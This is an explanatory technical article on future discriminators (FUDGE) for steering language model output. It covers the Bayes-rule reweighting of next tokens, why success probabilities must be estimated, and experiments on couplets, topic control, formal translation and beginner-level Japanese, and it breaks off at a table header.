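# Future discriminators: steering a language model by the predicted judgement of its finished text

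## How a judgement on the finished text becomes a weight on the next token

Future discriminators are a technique for controlling what a language model writes without retraining it. A language model writes one token at a time, but the properties people usually want to control belong to the whole text. A translation is formal or informal, a line of verse rhymes or doesn't, and often nobody can be sure which until the last word. A future discriminator is a second model, usually a smaller one, that reads the unfinished text and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the wanted property. That estimate raises or lowers the probability of each possible next token. Yang and Klein (2021) gave the technique its name in *FUDGE*, short for Future Discriminators for Generation. The technique rests on an older, one-line identity, and the difficulty is that one quantity in it can't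 be computed exactly for real text.

### Tokens, prefixes and completions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, has roughly 150,000 of them. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) writes with the end marker as its own factor:

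p(text) = p(token 1) · p(token 2 | token 1) · … · p(end | all tokens)

The base model is the unchanged language model, whose probabilities are p. A prefix is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and a completion is a finished text that continues a prefix. A rollout is a completion sampled in full from a model, typically as a training example. The judgement is whether a completion is good or not good, where "good" means only that the text has the wanted property. It may come from a fixed rule, a trained classifier or a human reader.

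The success probability, g(prefix), is the probability that the finished text will be good if the base model writes the rest. For a text that is already finished, g is 1 if the text is good and 0 if it is not. A future discriminator estimates g, whereas a prefix classifier scores the unfinished text as if it were finished. The two results can differ widely. For example, "The film was not" looks like the start of a complaint, so a prefix classifier for favourable reviews may well give it a low score, even though "not bad" is a likely ending.

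### The target, and the slow way to reach it

The aim is to draw texts from p(text | good), the base model's own distribution restricted to good texts. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(text | good) = p(text) / g(prompt) if the text is good, and 0 otherwise.

Conditioning multiplies the probability of every good text by the same factor, 1/g(prompt). If one good text was twice as likely as another under the base model, it remains twice as likely. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out that only conditioning preserves these relative probabilities. That matters because the judgement covers only one property. Yang and Klein give the example of a Spanish-to-English translator that must write formally. Formal English is useless if it changes the meaning of the Spanish. The formality judge doesn't check meaning,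 so preserving it depends on the base model's probabilities.

There is also a sense in which this target changes the base model as little as possible. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, ask for the distribution nearest to the base model among all those that never produce a bad text. They measure nearness by KL divergence, which expresses in nats how far one probability distribution lies from another. The answer is p(text | good), at a distance of ln(1/g(prompt)) from the base model. (Meng and colleagues write the divergence from p to the new distribution. In that direction it is infinite for every candidate as soon as the base model can write a bad text, so the result needs the opposite direction, from the new distribution to p.)

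We can sample exactly from the target by rejection sampling. We draw a whole text from the base model, keep it if it is good, and otherwise discard it and start again. Each attempt succeeds with probability g(prompt), so the expected number of attempts is 1/g(prompt), or two when half of all texts are good.

The number of attempts needed climbs quickly for rarer properties. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-0.5B for a one-sentence story without the letter "e" and sampled 32 tokens each time. Of 10,000 responses, 6 avoided the letter and did not end early. At that rate, getting one such 32-token text takes about 1,700 attempts, or some 53,000 tokens. With only six successes, the true rate could easily be half or double the measured one, but the order of magnitude is clear enough.

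*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) speeds up rejection sampling by recording each prefix that has broken the constraint and removing its probability from later draws. The sampling remains exact. This helps most when an early token can break the constraint, as a forbidden "e" in the third word does. If the verdict depends on the whole text, a failed attempt rules out little beyond that one text.

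### Bayes' rule for the next token

The alternative is to steer each token as it comes. This requires the probability of the next token given both the prefix and the fact that the finished text will be good. Bayes' rule turns that into

p(token | prefix, good) = p(token | prefix) · p(good | prefix, token) / p(good | prefix).

The first factor on the right is the base model's ordinary next-token probability. The other two are success probabilities, one for the prefix with the candidate token added and one for the prefix without it. In the notation above:

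p(token | prefix, good) = p(token | prefix) · g(prefix + token) / g(prefix)

The formula holds wherever g(prefix) is above zero, meaning a good completion is still possible. The ratio at the end is the token's weight. A token that raises the chance of a good completion has a ratio above 1 and becomes more likely, while one that lowers the chance becomes less likely. Rohatgi and colleagues credit the observation to Yang and Klein. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a study of models that must write inside a formal grammar, derives the same formula and identifies it as a version of Doob's h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on a future event.

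In a small example, the prefix is "The film was" and a text is good if it is favourable to the film. The base model gives the next token as "not" with probability 0.5, "great" with 0.3 and "dull" with 0.2. It then continues "not" as "not bad" with probability 0.4, "great" as "great fun" with 0.9 and "dull" as "dull at first" with 0.1. These last three figures are the tokens' success probabilities, because each token has exactly one good completion.

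| Next token | Base probability | Success probability g | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.408 |
| great | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.551 |
| dull | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.041 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.49 | 1.000 |

The last column is each product divided by 0.49. "Great" becomes more probable than "not", and "dull" falls to a fifth of its former probability but stays possible, since a favourable sentence can begin that way.

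Listing the finished texts gives the same answer without Bayes' rule:

| Finished text | Probability under the base model | Judgement | Probability given good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | good | 0.20 / 0.49 = 0.408 |
| anything else after "not" | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | not good | 0 |
| great fun | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | good | 0.27 / 0.49 = 0.551 |
| anything else after "great" | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | not good | 0 |
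| dull at first | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | good | 0.02 / 0.49 = 0.041 |
| anything else after "dull" | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | not good | 0 |

The good texts have a total probability of 0.49 under the base model, so rejection sampling would need about two attempts here, while the reweighted sampler needs one.

### Why the ratios cancel over a whole text

Getting one token right would be of little use if small discrepancies built up along the text. With exact success probabilities there are none. Multiply the formula over every token after the prompt:

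[p(token 1) · g(token 1) / g(prompt)] × [p(token 2 | token 1) · g(tokens 1–2) / g(token 1)] × …

Here the prompt stands silently in front of every prefix. Each g in the middle of the text occurs twice, once above the line at its own step and once below the line at the next, so it cancels. What survives is the product of the base probabilities, the g of the finished text on top and the g of the prompt underneath:

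p(text) · g(text) / g(prompt)

Since g(text) is 1 for a good text and 0 for a bad one, this is exactly p(text | good). Mathematicians call such a product telescoping. Meng and colleagues give this proof and add that no other set of next-token probabilities produces the same distribution over finished texts.

In the example, the sampler draws "not" first with probability 0.408. At the next step, "bad" has a base probability of 0.4 and a success probability of 1, because the text is then finished and good. The success probability g after "not" was 0.4, so the new probability of "bad" is 0.4 × 1 / 0.4 = 1. The sampler therefore always completes "not" with "bad", and "not bad" comes out with probability 0.408, which matches the enumeration. Drawing a token with a low success probability is thus not a mistake in itself. If the sampler draws "dull", the later steps still always lead to "at first".

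Using g to choose each token can take far less computation than rejection sampling. Rohatgi and colleagues use a toy model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, where a text is good if it contains no c. For a text of 32 letters, g at the start is (2/3)^32, so rejection sampling needs about 430,000 whole texts on average. At each step, though, the correction only raises the probabilities of a and b from 1/3 to 1/2. Someone who knows g can draw one letter at a time, reject any c, and finish after about 48 draws. More generally, Rohatgi and colleagues state that the number of texts whole-text rejection needs grows with the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any text. The number of draws token-by-token rejection needs grows with the largest such factor for a single token, times the length. The whole-text factor can be much larger because the per-token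 factors multiply, so a factor of 2 per token can become 2 to the power of the length.

### The averaging property

The sum of the products in the first table, 0.49, was also the total probability of the good texts. This holds in general. Whatever token comes next, the text must then go on to be good or not, so the chance of success before the token is the average of the chances after it, weighted by how often the base model writes each token:

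g(prefix) = sum over tokens of p(token | prefix) · g(prefix + token)

This averaging property explains the denominator in the identity, because dividing by g(prefix) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In practice, there is no need to compute g(prefix) separately. It is enough to multiply each base probability by the success probability of the extended prefix, then divide by the sum of these products. An error that inflates every candidate's estimated success probability by the same factor does no harm at this step, because the division cancels it.

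Unlike g itself, an estimate of g may violate the averaging property. The sum of the products after a prefix then differs from the estimate for the prefix itself, so the cancellation along the text is no longer exact and errors can accumulate with length.

Masking is a cruder and very common method, often used by programs that force a model to write valid code or data. It forbids every token that would make a valid text impossible and keeps the proportions among the remaining tokens, which amounts to replacing g by 1 wherever g is above zero. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that masking gives the right next-token probabilities only if all the permitted tokens have the same success probability. In the film example they do not. All three openings can still lead to a good text, so masking permits all of them at the first step and then forces the good ending at the next. The sampler writes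 "not bad" with probability 0.5, "great fun" with 0.3 and "dull at first" with 0.2. The correct values are 0.408, 0.551 and 0.041. Every finished text is good, but "dull at first" appears almost five times too often.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows the same drift in a grammar with 17 valid strings, to which the base model assigns equal probability. Each string should have a probability of 1/17, but masking doesn't achieve this because it ignores the total probability of the valid continuations of each permitted token. If one first token led to a single valid string and another led to the other sixteen, the tokens should receive 1/17 and 16/17, but masking would keep the base model's ratio between them.

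### From a verdict to a weight

Nothing in the derivation depends on the judgement being a yes or a no. Rohatgi and colleagues replace it with a weight on finished texts, which they call a tilt: any function w(text) that is never negative. The target becomes the distribution in which the probability of a text is proportional to p(text) · w(text). In place of the success probability stands the expected weight,

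V(prefix) = the average of w(text) over the base model's completions of the prefix,

and the identity carries over unchanged:

new probability of token = p(token | prefix) · V(prefix + token) / V(prefix)

The ratios still cancel, and V still has the averaging property. If good texts have weight 1 and bad texts have weight 0, V equals g, as in the original case.

Weights can favour some texts without banning the others. Suppose a favourable sentence about the film has weight 3 and any other sentence weight 1. After "not", the expected weight is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. After "great" it is 2.8, and after "dull" 1.2. Multiplying these by the base probabilities gives 0.90, 0.84 and 0.24. Dividing each by their sum, 1.98, gives the new probabilities, 0.455, 0.424 and 0.121. They lie between the base model's values and the strict ones, and about 74 per cent of the finished texts are now favourable,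 up from 49. Meng and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They first fix the desired share of good texts, such as 80 per cent of sentences about sports, and then calculate the two weights that produce it.

The most common use starts from a numerical score for the finished text, a reward r, and sets w = exp(r/β). The temperature β is positive, and a smaller β makes differences in reward count for more. The resulting distribution maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, which is also a standard objective when developers retrain language models on human preferences. V averages the weights rather than taking the weight of the average reward. If half the completions of a prefix have reward 0 and half have reward 2, with β = 1, the expected weight is about 4.2, while a completion with the average reward of 1 would have a weight of about 2.7. The better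 completions count for more than their number suggests because the sampler will go on to favour them.

V appears under different names in several literatures. Rohatgi and colleagues call it a value function. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call it the optimal twist function and derive the same averaging rule for it. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) studies rewards that arrive token by token and calls this factor a future correction. A sampler that omits it and weights each token only by its own reward is guaranteed to be exact only at the final token.

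### Why g has to be estimated

In principle, we can use the averaging property to compute g by judging every finished text, then working backwards and averaging at each step until we reach the prompt. This took six lines in the film example, but for 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, there are more than 10¹⁶⁰ possible texts, too many to judge.

Cleverer bookkeeping does not remove the obstacle in general. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves this for a simple condition, that the text has a given length. The proof uses a logical formula in m yes-or-no variables and a language model that first writes m random bits, read as one setting of the variables. If the setting satisfies the formula, the model ends the text at once. Otherwise, it writes one more token before ending. Each step is easy to compute, but the probability that the text ends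 straight after the bits equals the share of all settings that satisfy the formula, so an exact value of g would give the number of solutions. Counting them is #P-hard, and no efficient method is known for problems in this class.

The theorem is about exact values in the worst case and does not rule out good approximations on ordinary text. The obvious approximation is to sample many rollouts from a prefix and take the fraction that turn out good, but this takes a lot of compute. For the story without an "e", with g near 0.0006 at the start, a margin of error of 10 per cent requires about 170,000 rollouts for one prefix, and the sampler needs a value for every candidate token at every position.

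Pachet and Roy also identify when exact computation remains possible. If a model's next-token probabilities depend only on a bounded state, as in a Markov model with finitely many states, then all prefixes that end in the same state have the same probabilities for what follows. The backward averaging can then run over states instead of prefixes, which keeps it manageable for simple rule-like conditions. A modern language model conditions on the entire prefix, so its prefixes can't be grouped this way.

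Practical methods therefore keep the identity but estimate g in different ways. FUDGE trains a classifier on prefixes of labelled texts. Other methods compare two language models trained on texts of opposite classes, learn from the base model's own rollouts, adapt a model of human preferences to unfinished text, or compute g exactly in a simpler model that approximates the base model.

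## FUDGE: training a classifier to forecast the final label

Researchers were already reweighting next-token probabilities before Yang and Klein proposed using a forecast as the weight. The earlier methods scored either the next word alone or the text so far. Their failures explain why FUDGE trains its classifier to forecast the final label.

### Weighted decoding and PPLM

In weighted decoding, a program adds a bonus or a penalty to the score of each candidate word before it chooses one. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, used it to control a small chatbot. Leaving aside the bookkeeping for comparing several partial replies, the score of a candidate was

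score(word) = ln p(word | prefix) + weight × feature(word)

Adding a constant to a log-probability multiplies the probability, so the feature takes the place of the success probability in Bayes' rule. To make the chatbot ask more questions, See and colleagues set the feature to 1 for the question mark and for words such as "how", "what" and "who", and to 0 for everything else. But whether a reply is a question depends on the whole reply, and they acknowledge that the method is limited because users must recast any property of an utterance as a property of single words.

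The recasting caused problems. A positive weight on question words could produce replies such as "Who? When? How?", while a negative weight discouraged harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit". Rewarding words related to the other speaker's last message kept the chatbot on the subject at a moderate weight, but produced a list of coffee drinks at a large one.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) describes a different method, PPLM, which changes the base model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. Before each token, PPLM scores the text for the wanted attribute and slightly adjusts the stored activations to raise that score. It repeats this 3 to 10 times, then draws a token from the altered probabilities. Two further terms keep the result close to the unchanged model, because otherwise the text soon stops making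 sense.

PPLM's score also extends only one token ahead. For a topic, it is the total probability of a list of topic words at the next position. For sentiment, it comes from a one-layer classifier that Dathathri and colleagues trained on whole sentences and then applied to the text so far plus one more token. They call this approach greedy.

PPLM worked fairly well on the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Human raters found 11.1 per cent of the unchanged model's texts on topic and 46.9 per cent of PPLM's. The share rose to 51.7 per cent when PPLM also generated several texts and kept the best. A weighted-decoding baseline reached 35.7 per cent. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting the activations is more effective than reweighting the output. However, their baseline only rewarded words on the topic list. FUDGE also reweights the output and later beat PPLM on the same topics,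 so the baseline's weakness probably came from what its weights measured.

### Why a prefix classifier gives the wrong weights

The film example from the previous section illustrates the error. Suppose a classifier trained on finished reviews scores "The film was not" at 0.1, "The film was great" at 0.9 and "The film was dull" at 0.1.

| Next token | Base probability | Prefix classifier's score | Product | New probability | Correct probability |
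|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.147 | 0.408 |
| great | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.794 | 0.551 |
| dull | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.059 | 0.041 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.34 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the score for "not" is wrong, at 0.1 instead of 0.4, but it changes all three new probabilities. The other two scores happen to equal the true success probabilities. At the next step the text is complete and the classifier judges it correctly, so the sampler still finishes "not" with "bad". It produces "not bad" with probability 0.147, about a third of the correct rate. Every finished text is still favourable, so checking only the success rate would not reveal the error.

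The classifier here may be excellent at the task it was trained for, but forecasting is a different task. *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation* (Tu, Yavuz and colleagues, 2023) measured how much harder forecasting is for existing models. The goal was to generate sentences that contain given keywords. If "snow" must appear, "winter" is a better next word than "summer", even when the base model gives "summer" a higher probability. The paper scored text by the probability that a language model assigns to a description of the constraint placed after the text.

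To test the score, they paired sentences that contained all the keywords with sentences from ChatGPT that they assumed did not. The models they tried ranked whole sentences accurately but did much worse on pairs of prefixes that differed only in the last word. Many open models still ranked over 60 per cent of these pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the drop in accuracy is unavoidable because one word often leaves the outcome open, so even a ranking by the exact success probabilities would disagree with some of the labels.

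### Every prefix carries the final label

Yang and Klein turn a classifier into a forecaster by changing its training examples. They start with texts labelled 1 for good or 0 for not good. Every prefix of a text, from its first token alone to the full text, becomes a training example with the label of the whole text.

If each word is one token, "The film was not bad" yields five examples labelled 1, and "The film was not good" yields five labelled 0. The two texts share their first four prefixes, so "The film was not" appears in the training data once with each label. This conflict is deliberate, because the classifier can account for both labels only by giving the prefix a probability.

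The training loss determines which probability. For an example on which the classifier outputs s, the usual loss is −ln s if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − s) if it is 0. Take one fixed prefix, and let q be the share of the texts beginning with it that have the label 1. The average loss on that prefix is

L(s) = −q · ln s − (1 − q) · ln(1 − s)

and its slope is

−q/s + (1 − q)/(1 − s).

The slope is zero only at s = q. The loss decreases as s rises to q and increases beyond it, so the loss is lowest there. The best possible output is therefore q, the probability of the final label given the prefix.

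In the film example, about 500 of 1,000 texts sampled from the base model would begin with "not", and about 200 of those would end in "bad", so the share q is 0.4. A classifier that outputs 0.4 has an average loss of 0.673 on this prefix, compared with 0.984 for one that outputs 0.1. Training therefore moves the score from the prefix classifier's answer towards the correct one.

The share q depends on where the texts came from. If the base model wrote them, q approaches the success probability g as the sample grows. If people wrote them, q is the chance that a text a person began this way ends up good, which may be a different number. (The section on NADO deals with that mismatch.)

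Long texts supply more examples than short ones, but each text supplies only one example for any given prefix, so its length does not bias q. A bigger difficulty is that almost every prefix of more than a few words occurs only once in the training data. For such a prefix, the classifier sees a single 0 or 1 rather than a share, and must infer the probability from similar prefixes. The derivation identifies the goal of training, but how close a small network gets to it has to be tested by experiment.

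So a forecaster differs from a prefix classifier in its training label, since both take unfinished text as input. This distinction is easy to miss in later work that uses the FUDGE name. In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026), for example, a clickbait model scores the headline so far plus each candidate token, and the program lowers the probability of tokens that raise the score. That score is a forecast if the training examples paired unfinished headlines with the labels of the finished ones. A model trained only on whole headlines would repeat the "not bad" error.

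### How FUDGE chooses a token

Once the predictor is trained, each token takes five steps:

1. The base model reads the prefix and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The program keeps the 200 most probable tokens and drops the rest.
3. It appends each of the 200 to the prefix and runs the predictor on all the extended prefixes.
4. It adds the logarithm of each predicted success probability to the logarithm of the base probability, which is the same as multiplying the two.
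5. It rescales the results so that they sum to 1, and chooses the next token from them.

The predictor must divide text into the same tokens as the base model. Beyond that, FUDGE needs only the base model's output probabilities, whereas PPLM needs access to the model's internals. One advantage, according to Yang and Klein, is that a user can later switch to a larger base model with the same vocabulary. The predictor would still work, but its forecasts would reflect how the old model finishes a text.

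Step 2 saves computation. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so without pruning the predictor would have to score about 250 times as many prefixes. But a token outside the top 200 gets probability zero, even if the predictor would have scored it highly.

Keeping only the top 200 tokens can exclude many of the good completions when these are rare. Suppose the top 200 tokens hold 95 per cent of the base probability and lead to a good text 1 per cent of the time, while the remaining tokens hold 5 per cent and lead to one 20 per cent of the time. The kept tokens then contribute 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 to the total probability of a good text, and the dropped ones contribute 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which is more than half of the total.

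Yang and Klein tested the cut-off on their topic task. The main score was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400, so the cut-off lowers the score only slightly there. This is as one would expect, since ordinary words can move a text towards politics or space. Rhyme is more demanding because only a few words will do at the end of a line, and we can't tell from the topic result whether the top 200 usually include one.

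In their experiments with GPT-2, Yang and Klein narrow the choice further with top-k sampling, drawing each token from only the 10 highest-scoring candidates. Because of both restrictions and the predictor's own errors, FUDGE samples only approximately from p(text | good). Yang and Klein acknowledge that it does not guarantee a good text.

### Completing a couplet

The poetry experiment is the cleanest of Yang and Klein's three tests, because fixed rules define success. The program receives the first line of a couplet and must write a second line that has ten syllables in iambic metre (unstressed, stressed, and so on), rhymes with the first, and ends a sentence. Yang and Klein took the 154 opening lines from the final couplets of Shakespeare's sonnets. The base model was GPT-2 Medium, which Dathathri and colleagues had also used.

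Yang and Klein trained three small recurrent networks, one each for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, on 10 million texts sampled from the base model, GPT-2 Medium. They cut passages of 10 to 30 syllables out of these texts and removed up to ten syllables from the end of each. The networks learned to predict properties of the full passage from what was left. Two of them also received the number of syllables still to come, and the rhyme network received the desired sound.

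This set-up works even though the 10 million samples contained essentially no correct couplets. Every passage of ordinary prose has some stress pattern and some final sound, so each network could learn its own property from such passages.

| Method | Share of correct couplets | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unchanged | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
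| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

Fine-tuning here means training the base model further on passages marked with their metre, rhyme sound and sentence ending, so that it learns to write to such a specification. FUDGE succeeded about twice as often as the fine-tuned model, and a gap this large over 154 openings is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.0001).

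The extra correctness came with less predictable text. Perplexity, which measures how badly another language model (here the original GPT) predicts the words, rose from 44.3 to 70.9, and the grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44. Any method that satisfies the rule will raise perplexity somewhat, because the base model rarely writes rhyming pentameter. Shakespeare's own lines score 333.8, so high perplexity does not necessarily mean bad writing. His success rate of 0.45 is also misleading, because the rule rejects loose rhymes and words missing from a modern pronouncing dictionary.

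PPLM's score of zero is weak evidence about forecasting. Yang and Klein also split PPLM's task into metre, rhyme and sentence ending, but its predictors read GPT-2's last layer of activations instead of the text, and those for metre and rhyme were very poor. Yang and Klein suspect that this layer does not hold the information they need in an easily usable form.

One of the successful couplets shows how a forecast can help with rhyme. Shakespeare's line ends in "I fear", and FUDGE continued with "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." After "That's", the line has seven syllables. "Clear" would make sense there and rhyme, but it would be the eighth syllable, and the line would need another rhyme two syllables later. "Pretty" doesn't rhyme, but its two syllables make "clear" the tenth. A bonus for rhyming words would have favoured "clear" immediately, while a forecast of the sound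 at the end of the line can favour "pretty". A single line could turn out this way by luck. The success rate is better evidence, since the same base model without the predictors never produced a correct couplet from these openings.

Some of the failed lines miss the rhyme or have the wrong number of syllables, and others end in a string of punctuation marks. In one case the given line ends in "prognosticate", which is not in the pronouncing dictionary, so no answer could have passed the rule.

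### Keeping to a topic

Because no simple rule can decide whether a text is about science or politics, Yang and Klein followed the set-up of Dathathri and colleagues, which represents each topic with a list of words. They generated three 80-token texts for each combination of seven topics and 20 neutral openings, such as "The issue focused on", or 420 texts in all.

The predictor takes a prefix and a word, and estimates the probability that the word will appear later in the text. It too learned from the 10 million GPT-2 samples. A text about space need not mention every word on the space list, so Yang and Klein treated "on topic" as the appearance of four words picked at random from the list. For a list of N words, they added

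(4/N) × the sum of ln P(word appears later | prefix) over the list

to each candidate's log-probability. This is the average log-probability of a random set of four. It differs somewhat from the log of the average probability, and it penalises a token more severely for ruling out even one word.

They scored the results with a second list, not given to the methods, of words closely related to those on the first. The main figure is the average number of different words from this hidden list in each text. Human raters also compared FUDGE with each of the other methods, judging which texts were on topic and rating their fluency from 1 to 5. In the table, the figures in brackets are FUDGE's from the same comparison.

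| Method | Hidden-list words per text | Share on topic, human raters | Fluency, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unchanged | 0.22 | 0.16 (0.78) | 4.11 (4.30) |
| Fine-tuned | 0.28 | 0.24 (0.76) | 3.95 (4.22) |
| Word-level weighting | 0.14 | 0.49 (0.75) | 2.50 (4.21) |
| PPLM | 0.48 | 0.45 (0.74) | 4.05 (4.16) |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | | |

The word-level method adds a fixed bonus to every word on the list. Raters found about half of its texts on topic, but its fluency was very poor because it often repeated the listed words. One text about politics degenerates into repeating "imports" over and over. The repetition also explains why the method scored only 0.14 on the hidden list, below the unchanged model. Yang and Klein had tuned the bonus on a separate fantasy topic. A bonus of 2 had almost no effect, 4 looked reasonable, and at 8 the variety of the text collapsed. They chose 4,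 but it still failed on the seven test topics.

FUDGE reweights the same probabilities and avoids the collapse, so output reweighting alone did not cause it. One of FUDGE's texts about space introduces "a mysterious ship" that would land on Earth. "Ship" is not on the topic list, but it gives the text a natural way to reach "Earth", which is on the list.

FUDGE's advantage over PPLM is less certain on the automatic measure (0.59 against 0.48, p = 0.04) than in the human ratings (0.74 against 0.45). Yang and Klein ran PPLM without the option to generate several texts and keep the best. In Dathathri and colleagues' tests, that option added only about five percentage points for topics but nearly doubled PPLM's accuracy on sentiment, from 39.6 to 73.7 per cent. FUDGE produced the 420 texts in about 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours on the same hardware.

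### Translating into formal English

In the third experiment, the output had to be formal English and still be a proper translation of the input. The inputs were transcripts of informal Spanish telephone conversations, full of false starts. The base model was a ready-made Spanish-to-English translator.

Yang and Klein trained the formality predictor on a public collection of formal and informal English sentences about entertainment and music, whereas they trained the couplet and topic predictors on the base model's own text. At best, the formality predictor estimates how likely a sentence from that collection is to be formal, given the sentence's opening words.

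They measured meaning with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The references were more fluent rewrites of the original English versions. Formality was scored by a separate classifier, which was trained on the same collection but on sentences about family and relationships.

| Method | BLEU | Formality | BLEU, translator fine-tuned on the calls | Formality, translator fine-tuned on the calls |
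|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator alone | 16.98 | 0.45 | 22.03 | 0.41 |
| FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 | 22.18 | 0.48 |
| Translator, then a style-transfer model | 7.87 | 0.96 | 9.63 | 0.97 |

FUDGE made the translations more formal without losing accuracy. The gain in formality is statistically significant (p < 0.0001) but small, and is often just a capital letter or a full stop. Some changes are larger, such as "Ah, in my, in England, for example" becoming "Ah, in England, for example".

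The style-transfer model, which rewrote the finished translation, scored almost perfectly on formality but lost more than half of the BLEU score. FUDGE avoids this loss because a formal word that mistranslates the Spanish starts with a low probability under the base model.

### Asking for several properties at once

FUDGE makes it easy to control several properties at once, because it can combine separately trained predictors by adding their log-probabilities to the base model's. In the couplet task, each token's base-model probability was therefore multiplied by three forecasts, for metre, rhyme and sentence ending.

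The product is correct if the properties are independent given the prefix:

P(A and B | prefix) = P(A | prefix) × P(B | prefix)

This does not always hold. Suppose a reply should be both short and polite, and the base model gives two opening words equal probability. After the first word, half of the replies are short and the other half are polite, but none is both. After the second word, 40 per cent of the replies are both short and polite, and the rest are neither.

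| Opening word | P(short) | P(polite) | Product | True P(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

Adding the log-probabilities gives the first word a new probability of 0.25/0.41, or 61 per cent. The correct probability is zero, because no reply that begins with that word can be good. Both predictors are exact in this example, so the error comes entirely from combining them.

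Dependence between the properties distorts the choice of token only when it makes the product wrong by different factors for different candidate tokens, since a shared factor cancels. This happens when the properties occur together after some tokens and exclude each other after others.

Yang and Klein describe the parts of their couplet rule as "roughly independent" and concede that the assumption may be imperfect for topic words. They make a similar assumption in the translation task, where the formality predictor receives only the English written so far, even though the Spanish sentence could show that an informal remark is coming.

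A single predictor trained on the combined label would avoid the problem, but it would need examples that have all the properties at once. The 10 million samples contained practically no such examples for couplets, so Yang and Klein could train only the separate predictors from that data.

### FUDGE with more recent models

Yang and Klein made their comparisons when base models could not reliably follow instructions. Today the obvious alternative to FUDGE is to ask the model directly for the kind of text you want. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) compared FUDGE with such requests on several models from about 2023. Paid raters scored 50 outputs per method and task from 1 to 10.

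On the untuned version of Mistral, FUDGE raised the score for avoiding toxic language from 6.48 to 7.38, with a stated margin of 0.43. The score for positive sentiment went from 7.26 to 7.63, within the margin of 0.51. A one-sentence request to the instruction-tuned version scored higher on both, at 7.86 and 8.11, while FUDGE on that version scored 7.35 and 7.49. Ashok and Póczos found the same pattern on most of their tasks. Requests worked less well for structural constraints, such as an exact number of words.

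FUDGE remains useful where asking the model doesn't work, such as in controlling how difficult its language is. In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) wanted a chatbot that beginners in Japanese could understand. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has roughly 200 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Medium.

Jin and colleagues built their predictor by fine-tuning ModernBERT, a compact model for classifying text. They trained it on sentences from a Japanese web corpus, sorted into the five levels of the standard proficiency test, from N5 (beginner) to N1 (expert). They used every prefix of each sentence, labelled with the level of the whole sentence. They point out that an ordinary difficulty classifier would not work, because the predictor has to judge a sentence before it is finished.

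N5 (beginner) sentences made up only about 1 per cent of the corpus, so they discarded sentences from the other levels until all five were equally common. This helps the predictor learn about the rare levels, but it also changes the meaning of the scores, which now apply to a collection where one sentence in five is at beginner level.

During generation, the predictor scores only the 50 most probable tokens. The program then mixes two raw scores, the numbers that a model turns into probabilities at its last step:

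new score = λ × predictor's score for the wanted level + (1 − λ) × base model's score

This rule is looser than Bayes' rule. With λ = 0.8, the value Jin and colleagues chose for their user study, the formula raises the base model's probabilities to the power 0.2. A token that is 1,000 times as likely as another under the base model keeps only a fourfold advantage before the predictor is applied. The text still stayed fluent, and they suggest this may be because the restriction to 50 candidates removes unsuitable words beforehand. Fluency fell sharply above λ = 0.9.

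They first let the chatbot talk to a simulated student in 75 conversations. The main measure, the share of words above the target level, was 15.7 per cent with a simple prompt, 14.4 per cent with a detailed one and 13.3 per cent with FUDGE at λ = 0.8. Generating five replies and keeping the easiest gave 14.7 per cent. With GPT-4 as the base model, that last method reached 13.1 per cent, slightly better than FUDGE on Qwen. FUDGE could not run on GPT-4 because it needs the probabilities of all the candidate tokens.

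In the user study, six students from Japanese courses at the University of Pennsylvania each held a six-turn conversation with every version. All four versions ran on Qwen. Neither the students nor the supervisor knew which version was which. After each reply, the students marked the words they did not understand and said whether they had understood the overall meaning.

| Method | Replies understood | Words not understood | Naturalness, out of 10 |
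|---|---|---|---|
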